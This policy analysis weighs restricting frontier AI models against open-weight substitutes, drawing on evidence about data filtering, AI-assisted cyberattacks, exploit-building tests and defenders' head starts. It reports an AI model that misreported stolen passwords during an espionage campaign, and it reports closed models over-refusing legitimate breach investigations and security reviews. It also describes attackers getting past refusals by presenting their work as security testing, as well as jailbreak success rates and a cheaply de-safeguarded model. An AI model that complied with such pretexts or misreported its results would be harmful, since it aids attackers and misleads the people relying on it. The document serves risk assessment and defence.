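Casper and colleagues review the evidence on filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Several studies have found that this substantially reduces what models know about the subject. The effect seems to last better through further training when developers remove a whole field of science. It does not seem to last when they remove only a niche topic or try to filter out a general tendency such as toxicity. With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to increase how much of each the attacker needs. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power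 needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

OpenAI's results from filtering training data were less encouraging. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training GPT-OSS. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as good at general tasks but was trained without the same cut. After both had been trained not to refuse, their biology scores were similar. This is a weak test of filtering, because half of a very large collection may still contain nearly all the relevant information, and the two models differed in other ways.

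The researchers read the same result more hopefully, as a sign that an attacker might gain little by training GPT-OSS on extra biology text. But they did not try restoring the documents that their filters had removed completely, which they list among the steps that might have made the model more dangerous. Their experiment also points to a limit of filtering, since a model with a browser can look up some of what it never learned. The browser was one of the main sources of improvement in biology.

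UK AISI also describes the evidence for filtering as early and its effectiveness in practice as unclear. Even perfect filtering would lower S only if every developer of a strong open-weight model used it, because an attacker can choose an unfiltered model. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because attackers need much of the same knowledge as programmers and defenders. This is another reason to expect different lags in biology and hacking.

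### The missing estimate

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 estimate for biology, like those for cyber, that gives the open-weight lag in months and states a method. SaferAI's "a few months" comes closest, but as reported it covers cyber and biology together and comes with no explanation of how the months are counted.

In its article on refusals, SecureBio writes that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if permissive open-weight models are nearly as capable. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's four-month estimate, which measures general ability rather than biology. SecureBio's argument is sound if the lag in biology is similar, but that lag still needs to be measured.

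The data for a proper estimate of the lag in biology may already exist. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of biology scores, including a combined Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch's general index. An evaluator could apply Epoch's lag calculation to it, after correcting for refusals. Some newer closed models score below their predecessors only because they refuse more, so the uncorrected lag would be too short. The evaluator should also report question-and-answer tests separately from longer tasks such as those in *ABC-Bench* (2026), where a model designs DNA fragments or programs a laboratory robot. On general ability, UK AISI found a gap of four months on a collection of mainstream benchmarks and up to eight months on longer tasks. The gap in biology could differ by as much between the two kinds of test, and a single figure would obscure this.

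## What attackers have actually used

Tests and trials show how well people can do with a substitute model, but not whether attackers switch to one when a restriction blocks their first choice. Whether they switch affects U in the formula for harm prevented, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker would have used the restricted model and loses access to it. The evidence on this comes from reports of real attacks, almost all of them hacking. Most of the well-documented cases involve closed models, partly because whoever runs those models can monitor their use.

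### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, scouting targets, writing exploits, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

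The 80–90% figure measures share of labour, not uplift. A state hacking unit already employs people who can do these jobs, and this one relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. The model probably increased the number of targets the group could attack at once (A in the formula) more than the group's chance of success against each one.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, decide how much to demand from each and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The model gave this attacker the capacity of a small team, so the uplift was probably larger than it was for the spies.

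Both attackers used a service whose owner could see what they were doing, and both lost their accounts. They must have either thought the better model was worth the risk or not expected anyone to notice. But open-weight models lagged further behind in 2025 than in mid-2026, so those choices are a poor guide to what attackers would do now.

### Attacks with open-weight models

Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an early case in July 2025. Malware called LAMEHUG sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands it got back to collect files from infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. A programmer could easily have written the same commands in advance, so the model added little. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that stores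 and runs open models, which gave investigators a connection to trace.

Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release in June 2026. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. An analyst at another firm, Halcyon, said criminals who had been buying illicit chatbots and stolen accounts from each other could now build their own. These comments show interest but don't establish that any attacks succeeded. Baker added that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

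The attack on Taiwan's government in July was more serious. Over four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked the passwords of 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli security firm Dream, cited in ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The agents also planned the next steps of the attack. The targets included the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency, according to Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026).

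Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed AI-assisted attacks from overseas but said the agencies had handled them, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Some experts called the campaign the first known fully autonomous attack on a government, while the ministry described a hybrid in which hackers combined conventional methods with agents such as OpenClaw. Whether humans were involved matters for estimating uplift, because skilled hackers can help a model past the steps where it gets stuck.

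It is also unclear how much the attack relied on open-weight models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes a tool assembled by eight AI models and calls it fully open source. But an open-source agent is only the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. OpenClaw is free to download and can use a closed model as easily as an open-weight one. The attack shows that free agent software can help hackers get into government systems, but it is weaker evidence that open-weight models can replace closed ones.

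The clearest known case of someone switching to GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to help involves a defender. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because safeguards prevented the leading US models from helping. Attackers can also switch to GLM-5.2 when closed models refuse their requests.

### Why open-weight attacks are harder to see

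A developer can read the requests that users send to its closed model but cannot see how they use other companies' models, so Anthropic's reports are about Claude. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own servers, no developer has a log of the requests. Investigators have to identify the model from whatever evidence he leaves behind, and they cannot tell from a stolen file which model helped to steal it.

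This can badly distort the count. Suppose attackers use closed and open-weight models equally, in 100 attacks each. If developers notice and publish 20% of the first group, and investigators can name the model in 2% of the second, the public record will contain 20 attacks with closed models and two with open-weight ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that attackers prefer closed models by ten to one. (The detection rates are invented, but the real ones almost certainly differ in the same direction.)

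Reports also take time. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings two months later, even though it had the attackers' own requests. The attack on Taiwan took about a month to reach the press. An attack with a privately run model could take much longer to become public, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

The people who report attacks also have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. These interests affect which cases they publicise, but are no reason to dismiss their evidence.

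Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this lack of visibility is itself the danger, because attackers could use privately run models to find unknown flaws and build reliable exploits without anyone noticing. If he is right, restricting a closed model could push some attackers to privately run models, where they would be harder to catch even if they became slightly less capable.

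### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, two weeks after announcing the model. This let anyone with the hardware privately run a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Before that, anyone who wanted such a model had to go through a company that could cut off access.

The model's safeguards were a minor obstacle. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3*, a summary by the web host Donweb, Anthropic's team spent about $4,400 making a version that rarely refused, and other developers published their own within days. If open access to a model of this class were enough to cause a disaster, signs of one should have begun to appear in September.

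Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, saw no such signs. On 6 October he argued that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing trends rather than suddenly changing the level of risk. He also observed that most known AI-assisted attacks had been publicly attributed to closed models.

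Lambert was answering strong predictions, which he quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Anthropic had written only that the consequences of such capabilities spreading could be severe, which could describe a steep rise in ordinary cybercrime. A quiet September therefore counts against the first two predictions more than against Anthropic's.

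Attacks on GitLab, a program that companies use to store and manage their code, show that an attack's timing is weak evidence that a newly released model was involved. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers exploited a critical GitLab flaw in September, about two weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. But *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) describes a similar attack on another GitLab flaw on or before 20 August, when the weights were not yet public.

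### The October disclosures

Two weeks after Lambert's post, so many serious flaws became public at once that people began to speak of "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight incidents from about a week. The biggest was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. An attacker could use them to run their own code on a web server.

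Attackers started using the PHP2Shell flaws before PHP released its fix on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The British government shut down 32 services, mostly as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026).

PHP2Shell provides little evidence about open-weight models, because defenders found the flaws and at least one of the teams used a closed model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with finding one of the two flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found both independently. The PHP Foundation said that a 2024 security audit had raised one of the flaws, but that work on a fix had repeatedly stalled. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that serious alarm began that month, after an outside review by AI companies.

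Attackers can still use open-weight models once a flaw is public. A model can compare the program before and after a fix, and the changes show attackers where to look. Google's analysts think hackers may find this easier than discovering new flaws. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an exploit for one publicly known flaw for $20.40. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that someone tried to use a newly disclosed GitLab flaw against the developers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, who rebuilt their server as a result. Such an attempt would look much the same whether the attacker had used GLM-5.3, a closed model or no AI.

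### What the counts show

If GLM-5.3 had greatly increased the number of attacks, the increase should have shown up in the number of flaws that attackers exploit. The table compares four counts. Google's figures come from Greig's *Google* (2026), and Cisco Talos's come from Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). VulnCheck's come from Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The last row, from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), counts the exploited flaws listed by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

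| Count | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Google, January to August 2026 | Rose from 5,045 to 10,740 a month | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| Cisco Talos, published 20 October | Up 105% on a year earlier | Up 37% (CISA's list) |
| VulnCheck, to 13 November | 100,222, about twice the total for 2025 | Steady at about 1.4% of published flaws |
| CISA's list, to 27 November | – | 324, against 224 in 2025 |

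Published flaws have risen faster than exploited ones on most of these counts, as one would expect if defenders are responsible for much of the increase. In an extreme example, Microsoft went from publishing about 100 security notices a month before June to 1,415 in October, and Talos counted only one of the October flaws as exploited. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also notes that part of the rise came from organisations working through a backlog of flaws that had never received an official number, so not every newly published flaw is a new danger.

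A steady 1.4% share in VulnCheck's data still means twice as many exploited flaws when there are twice as many flaws, or roughly 1,400 compared with 670 in 2025. That is a much bigger increase than on CISA's list, probably because the two organisations require different evidence before they count a flaw as exploited.

By Google's count, most of the increase came before GLM-5.3 could have had any effect. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month from January to August, compared with 11 a month in 2025, a rise of two-thirds. The reported growth of CISA's list rose from 37% in October to 45% in late November, which may mean that attacks picked up in the autumn or just that Talos and KBY Technologies compared different periods.

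A moderate increase would be hard to detect. CISA's list grew by about 30 flaws a month in 2026, or 90 in three months. Even if the additions were independent and had no upward trend, the monthly average for September to November would have to be about 24% above that of the previous eight months before chance became an unlikely explanation. The figures also don't measure the number of victims, and one exploited flaw can affect a single company or a million. The autumn's figures are therefore evidence against a sudden doubling of exploited flaws, but not against a 10% or 20% increase in attacks.

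### Lambert's reassessment and the replies

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software, and that he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. News had just broken that hackers might have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert gave this little weight as evidence of a new kind of harm because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of thefts.

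He argued that finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm. In an experiment he cited, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. This is a fair point about R and S, which both depend on every step of an attack. But criminals were luring people to harmful websites long before AI, so the exploit may have been the hardest part for many of them.

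The best reply to Lambert is that defenders had a head start by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out in August. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, almost all the flaws its staff had found were still unpatched. By the time of the GLM-5.3 release, Anthropic's partners had been searching their software with Mythos Preview for more than four months and, as Fasano and colleagues report, had found more than 10,000 flaws. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws at the same time. A calm September could therefore mean that Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as people feared, or that restricting it worked.

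One reason not to give the restriction too much credit is that, by 9 November, VulnCheck had attributed only 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. That count probably understates the programme's effect, since companies can fix flaws without publishing them, and a partner may receive the credit for a flaw it found with Anthropic's model. Still, it is hard to argue that finding those 442 flaws prevented a disaster.

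Another reply is that acceleration can do a lot of damage by itself, as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued about GLM-5.2 before GLM-5.3 appeared. The Next Web quotes him as arguing that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Lambert thinks open models also help to balance attack and defence, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. Both can be right, because a technology company with its own security team will benefit more from a free model than a hospital will.

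Lambert also accepts that it will take years to learn the true answer. He posted on 6 October, less than six weeks after the weights were released, and Anthropic took longer than that to investigate and disclose an attack on its own service. For now, a regulator can reasonably treat the most catastrophic forecasts as less likely than they seemed in April. But the lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 does not justify assuming that it caused none.

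### Whether the June shutdown left a trace

The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June looks like another natural experiment. If the models had been helping attackers, attacks might have fallen during the suspension, or attackers might have switched to other models.

Any effect the shutdown had on attacks would have been very small. Fable had been public for only three days, so few attackers could have come to depend on it, and Mythos 5 had gone only to vetted partners. Anthropic kept all its other models running. GLM-5.2 became free to download on the fourth day of the shutdown. OpenAI also made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive that month, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Comparing attacks before and during the shutdown would measure the combined effect of all these changes.

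Public counts are also too coarse for such a short period. At 30 flaws a month, about 19 would join CISA's list in 19 days, and that number would have to change by nearly half to stand out from chance. A flaw can also join the list well after attackers first use it. The number of published flaws would be misleading, because Microsoft's count began to climb around the same time for reasons unrelated to the order.

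The hackers discussed how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2, a new, cheap model. This is the closest thing to evidence that attackers switched models, but they would probably have had the same discussion if Fable had stayed online. During the shutdown, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded that progress in open-weight models was already making such restrictions pointless. This was a judgement about what attackers could do, made before there was any record of what they had done.

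Companies' private records could provide a better answer. Anthropic could check whether accounts that its filters had flagged on Fable between 9 and 12 June moved to its older models after the shutdown, became inactive, or returned in July. Companies that host GLM-5.2 could check whether suspicious requests rose on 12 June, when Fable became unavailable, or on 16 June, when the new weights came out. A government planning another restriction could ask for these records in advance, though they would not cover attackers who run a model on their own servers.

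## What a few months of delay is worth

Attackers can wait out a restriction if an open-weight model will catch up. In recent cyber tests, open-weight models took four to seven months to do so. The value of that delay depends on whether the harm would just happen later and on how much defenders get done in the meantime.

### When delay reduces harm and when it only postpones it

Some kinds of harm recur for as long as attackers have the tool. If a model makes online fraud easier, criminals can defraud new victims every month. A five-month restriction then prevents five months of extra fraud, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. The formula for harm prevented adds up monthly figures, so it fits this case well.

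The formula fits software flaws less well. An attacker who can't find a particular flaw in March may find it in August with an open-weight model. The formula counts the March attack as prevented, but the restriction has only postponed it unless somebody fixes the flaw before August. A regulator should therefore extend the calculation past the open-weight model's release and subtract the attacks that were only postponed.

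A simple model shows how much the speed of fixing matters. Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws. Attackers with a capable model exploit the remaining flaws at a rate of 10% a month, and defenders with the same model fix them at a rate d. If both sides start together, attackers get to a share 0.1 / (0.1 + d) of the flaws first. If defenders have a head start of T months, they leave only a fraction e^(−dT) of the flaws for attackers to find, and the attackers' share becomes

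e^(−dT) × 0.1 / (0.1 + d)

The table gives the results for a head start of four months.

| Defenders' monthly fixing rate | Flaws exploited, no head start | Flaws exploited, four-month head start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2% | 833 | 769 | 64 |
| 10% | 500 | 335 | 165 |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 175 |

If defenders fix nothing, the head start only postpones the attacks. It would also be worth less if they fixed flaws much faster than 30% a month, because they would then fix most of them before attackers could exploit them, even without a head start. The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time and which defenders can't fix in advance.

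Defenders also need the restricted model, or one close to it, during the head start. The June order took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including vetted partners, so it delayed defenders as well as attackers for two weeks.

### What defenders did with the head start

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420. Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, which is consistent with that total.

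Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the April fixes, and with about a third of another 111 that its staff found in other ways or fixed in other releases. That makes roughly 308, or nearly three-quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

Attackers would not have exploited all of these flaws. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check whether a flaw is usable, and it says that one serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The new model was also not the only reason the flaws were found. Mozilla had already found many flaws with a search system built around Opus 4.6, and it kept improving that system as it moved to the new model. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

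Mozilla could have found the same flaws even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction gave Mozilla time to fix them before attackers could search Firefox with the same model.

Results elsewhere were more mixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But the partners mostly haven't published how many of their own flaws they have fixed, so the best figures on fixing come from Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

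In that scan, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and found that 91% were real and 62% were correctly rated high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. That count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

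In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked again after almost five months, around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings. Its dashboard listed 421 as patched, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Even 421 is 1.6% of the findings, and about one in six of those that had reached a maintainer. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

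Treating those findings as the 1,000 flaws in the model above would be too pessimistic. It would imply that defenders fix well under 1% a month and that a four-month head start achieves very little, but many of the findings are minor or wrong. Among findings in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may also have dealt with the worst flaws first. Companies can also fix their own code faster than volunteers can. Anthropic says customers of a security tool running the public model Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

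In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more detail. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did. If he is right about that, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models, and the head start was mostly in writing exploits.

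Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if somebody else would have found it. In Garrity's data, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, which is weak evidence that others do find the same flaws.

### The gap between a fix and an installed update

A flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it, which may be weeks before the update reaches users. In the meantime, attackers who study the fix can attack everyone who hasn't updated. Developing an attack from a fix used to take skilled people a long time. The security firm Mandiant analyzed 25 flaws in 2020 and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

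*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI shortens that time. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's models 18 published fixes for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas the median fix in the test had taken 19 days to reach users.

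GLM-5.2, released that month, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. If it would also have managed one exploit in 18, R − S for this kind of attack was about 39 percentage points in June.

Mythos Preview did about as well on Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. It turned eight of 21 fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. No other model produced any. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's computers and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

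By October an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment that Lambert cited, in which GLM-5.3 built a web page that steals files from Firefox users. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public when each version came out. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

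The two experiments don't show that GLM-5.3 is better at this than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 needed only one way into each version and could choose among the available fixes, while Mythos Preview had to exploit a particular flaw each time. But GLM-5.3 had to get through the whole browser's defences, while Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the engine alone.

The $1,000 figure also excludes most of the work. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or over $16,000 per version, including preliminary tests and building a realistic copy of the environment. An attacker starting from nothing would also face some of those costs, but only once. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Similar attempts against Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider that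 strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or models.

These results lower the estimated value of a head start that defenders use only to find and fix flaws. Each fix protects the people who install it, but it also reveals a flaw that attackers can use against everyone who hasn't. Hospitals and factories often run equipment that they can update only during planned maintenance, so hundreds of new fixes in a month could even put them in more danger.

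Defenders can also use the delay to speed up their updates. Mozilla, for example, moved Firefox from roughly monthly to weekly minor updates. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, cutting the time a fix takes to reach users from 19 days to seven cuts the time he has to use the exploit from 17 days to five. Chrome also ships updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even weekly updates may be too slow, and they recommend keeping fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship.

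Changing a program's design can give longer protection than fixing individual flaws. Mozilla's engineers saw in their logs that the models had repeatedly tried and failed to escape the browser's internal barriers in one kind of way, because Mozilla had earlier changed the design to prevent it. Such a change lowers both R and S, and it keeps working after open-weight models catch up. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

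### What defenders lose

A restriction can also take a useful tool away from people who protect systems. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes an open letter in which security experts accused the June order of taking the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter is good evidence that security professionals wanted the models, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they failed to stop without them.

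The best-documented loss came in July, after the order had ended, when closed models' safeguards kept Hugging Face from using them to investigate its breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the blocks to the real attack commands that filled the log of more than 17,000 events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days and keeping stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

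Hugging Face lost some time but had a good substitute and the hardware to run it. A small hospital would probably have neither. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but it did not conclude that closed models should drop their safeguards.

Routine security work runs into the same problem. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng writes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete a security review of OpenWorker, his team's open-source program, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. He saw no security benefit in the refusals. But anyone can download OpenWorker's code, so the models could not easily distinguish its owners from someone planning to attack its users. A security professional quoted by SC Media still uses Opus 4.6 because newer models' safeguards increasingly block legitimate work.

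A regulator can count these losses in the same units as the harm prevented. In the earlier invented example, the restriction prevented $40 million of harm a year. Suppose it also delayed 200 investigations a year by two days each, and each extra day cost the victim $100,000. The delays would cost $40 million a year, which would cancel the benefit.

Substitutes reduce this loss just as they reduce the harm prevented. If an attacker can replace Fable with GLM-5.2, a defender often can too. The letter's two claims, that the order hurt defenders badly and that the models posed no real risk, are therefore hard to reconcile. Both could be true if defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do. A criminal can switch models in an afternoon, but a bank may need months to approve a new one, and its rules may forbid a Chinese model.

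Vetted access makes a restriction less of a hindrance to defenders, provided they are vetted before they need the model. A company that first applies to Anthropic's verification programme on the weekend of a break-in may get its answer too late.

### Why time buys less in biology

Defenders can fix a serious software flaw in weeks and send the fix to millions of computers, but they have no equally fast way to protect people from a new disease. Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully trialled vaccine in early December, almost 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Defenders preparing for a deliberate attack also wouldn't know which disease to expect.

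If the cyber lag of four to seven months holds for biology at all, it is therefore too short for many of the most important countermeasures. It might be enough time to extend the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or improve monitoring for outbreaks, if governments had already planned and paid for this. A regulator who counts on these measures should check that somebody is working on them.

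Even if nobody uses the delay to prepare, it can still prevent harm if the danger recurs. In the earlier example of a group that tries once in ten years to cause a disaster, the model added $100 million of expected harm a year, so keeping it from the group for five months prevents about $42 million of expected harm. But if the group is planning a single attack and can wait for an open-weight model, the delay prevents nothing unless defences improve or the group gives up.

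Restricting a model's help with biology also hinders defenders, because the people who develop vaccines and treatments ask many of the same questions as an attacker. Vetted access matters more for them if their work takes years, since they can't make up for a lost head start with a few quick fixes.

### How a restriction can change the lag

The calculations so far use a fixed lag, but a restriction may itself change how quickly open-weight models catch up. In the $40 million example, each month of delay prevents about $3.3 million of recurring harm, so a five-month lag prevents about $17 million. If the restriction delays the substitute's arrival by a month, that figure rises to $20 million, and if it brings the arrival forward by a month, it falls to about $13 million.

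A restriction could slow open developers by leaving them fewer outputs to distill. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. Kimi K3's strong general scores and weak exploit writing fit the accusation, since Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those outputs. If this explanation is right, filters slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as stopping individual attackers.

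But Kimi K3 could have the same pattern of scores if Moonshot hadn't trained it to write exploits. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubts that distillation can explain the model's performance, and reports that Lambert is also sceptical. Ball's view carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

GLM-5.3 shows that an open developer can make rapid progress in other ways. Z.ai produced it through further training, using AI agents to build many of the practice tasks and check the solutions. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did not intend the model to improve so much at exploiting security flaws. Withholding a closed model's outputs would do little to stop this kind of training, unless the agents were themselves closed models.

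Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, so it is a rough test of whether restricting a closed model lengthens the time open models take to catch up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits after about as long as AISI's estimated lag for publicly available closed models, so the restriction did not obviously slow Z.ai down. However, we can't tell from one case how long Z.ai would have taken with full access to Mythos Preview, and Z.ai could still learn from other closed models.

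A restriction could also speed up open models by sending them customers and investment. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the June order. The company said publicly that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Investors were also reacting to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had begun offering to subscribers two days earlier, so the order can't account for the whole rise.

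Usage figures are also hard to interpret. By the time of the order, Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models had more than 60% of the platform's traffic, while the American share had fallen from roughly 70% to 30% in a year. It attributed the change to better value for money. Because the trend began before the order and price is an obvious cause, it is weak evidence that the order created much demand. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer and people who run a model themselves.

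Hugging Face and Ng's team provide more direct evidence, because both switched to open-weight models when closed ones refused. But extra use doesn't necessarily fund a better model. People who download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own servers pay Z.ai nothing. Some may later buy a subscription, though, and a higher share price makes it easier to raise money.

Open developers can lengthen the lag by holding back a model's weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3 while vetted security partners tested it. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so partners could have fixed some flaws in that time but not a long list of them. Meanwhile, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and paid service. Attackers could try to use it there, but until the weights came out, Z.ai could monitor their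 requests and close their accounts.

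## Working out an estimate

A regulator who knows the lag, the gap between the models, and the speed of repairs still has to turn them into an estimate of harm prevented. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have a similar problem, because there are too few serious accidents to estimate their likelihood from past cases alone. They break an accident into steps, ask experts how likely each step is, and combine the answers. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method that does the same for AI misuse.

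### How quantitative risk modelling works

The modellers begin by choosing scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack would give 560 scenarios in the paper's cyber example, so they keep only those that are plausible, common in past records or likely to change with AI. For each scenario they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does.

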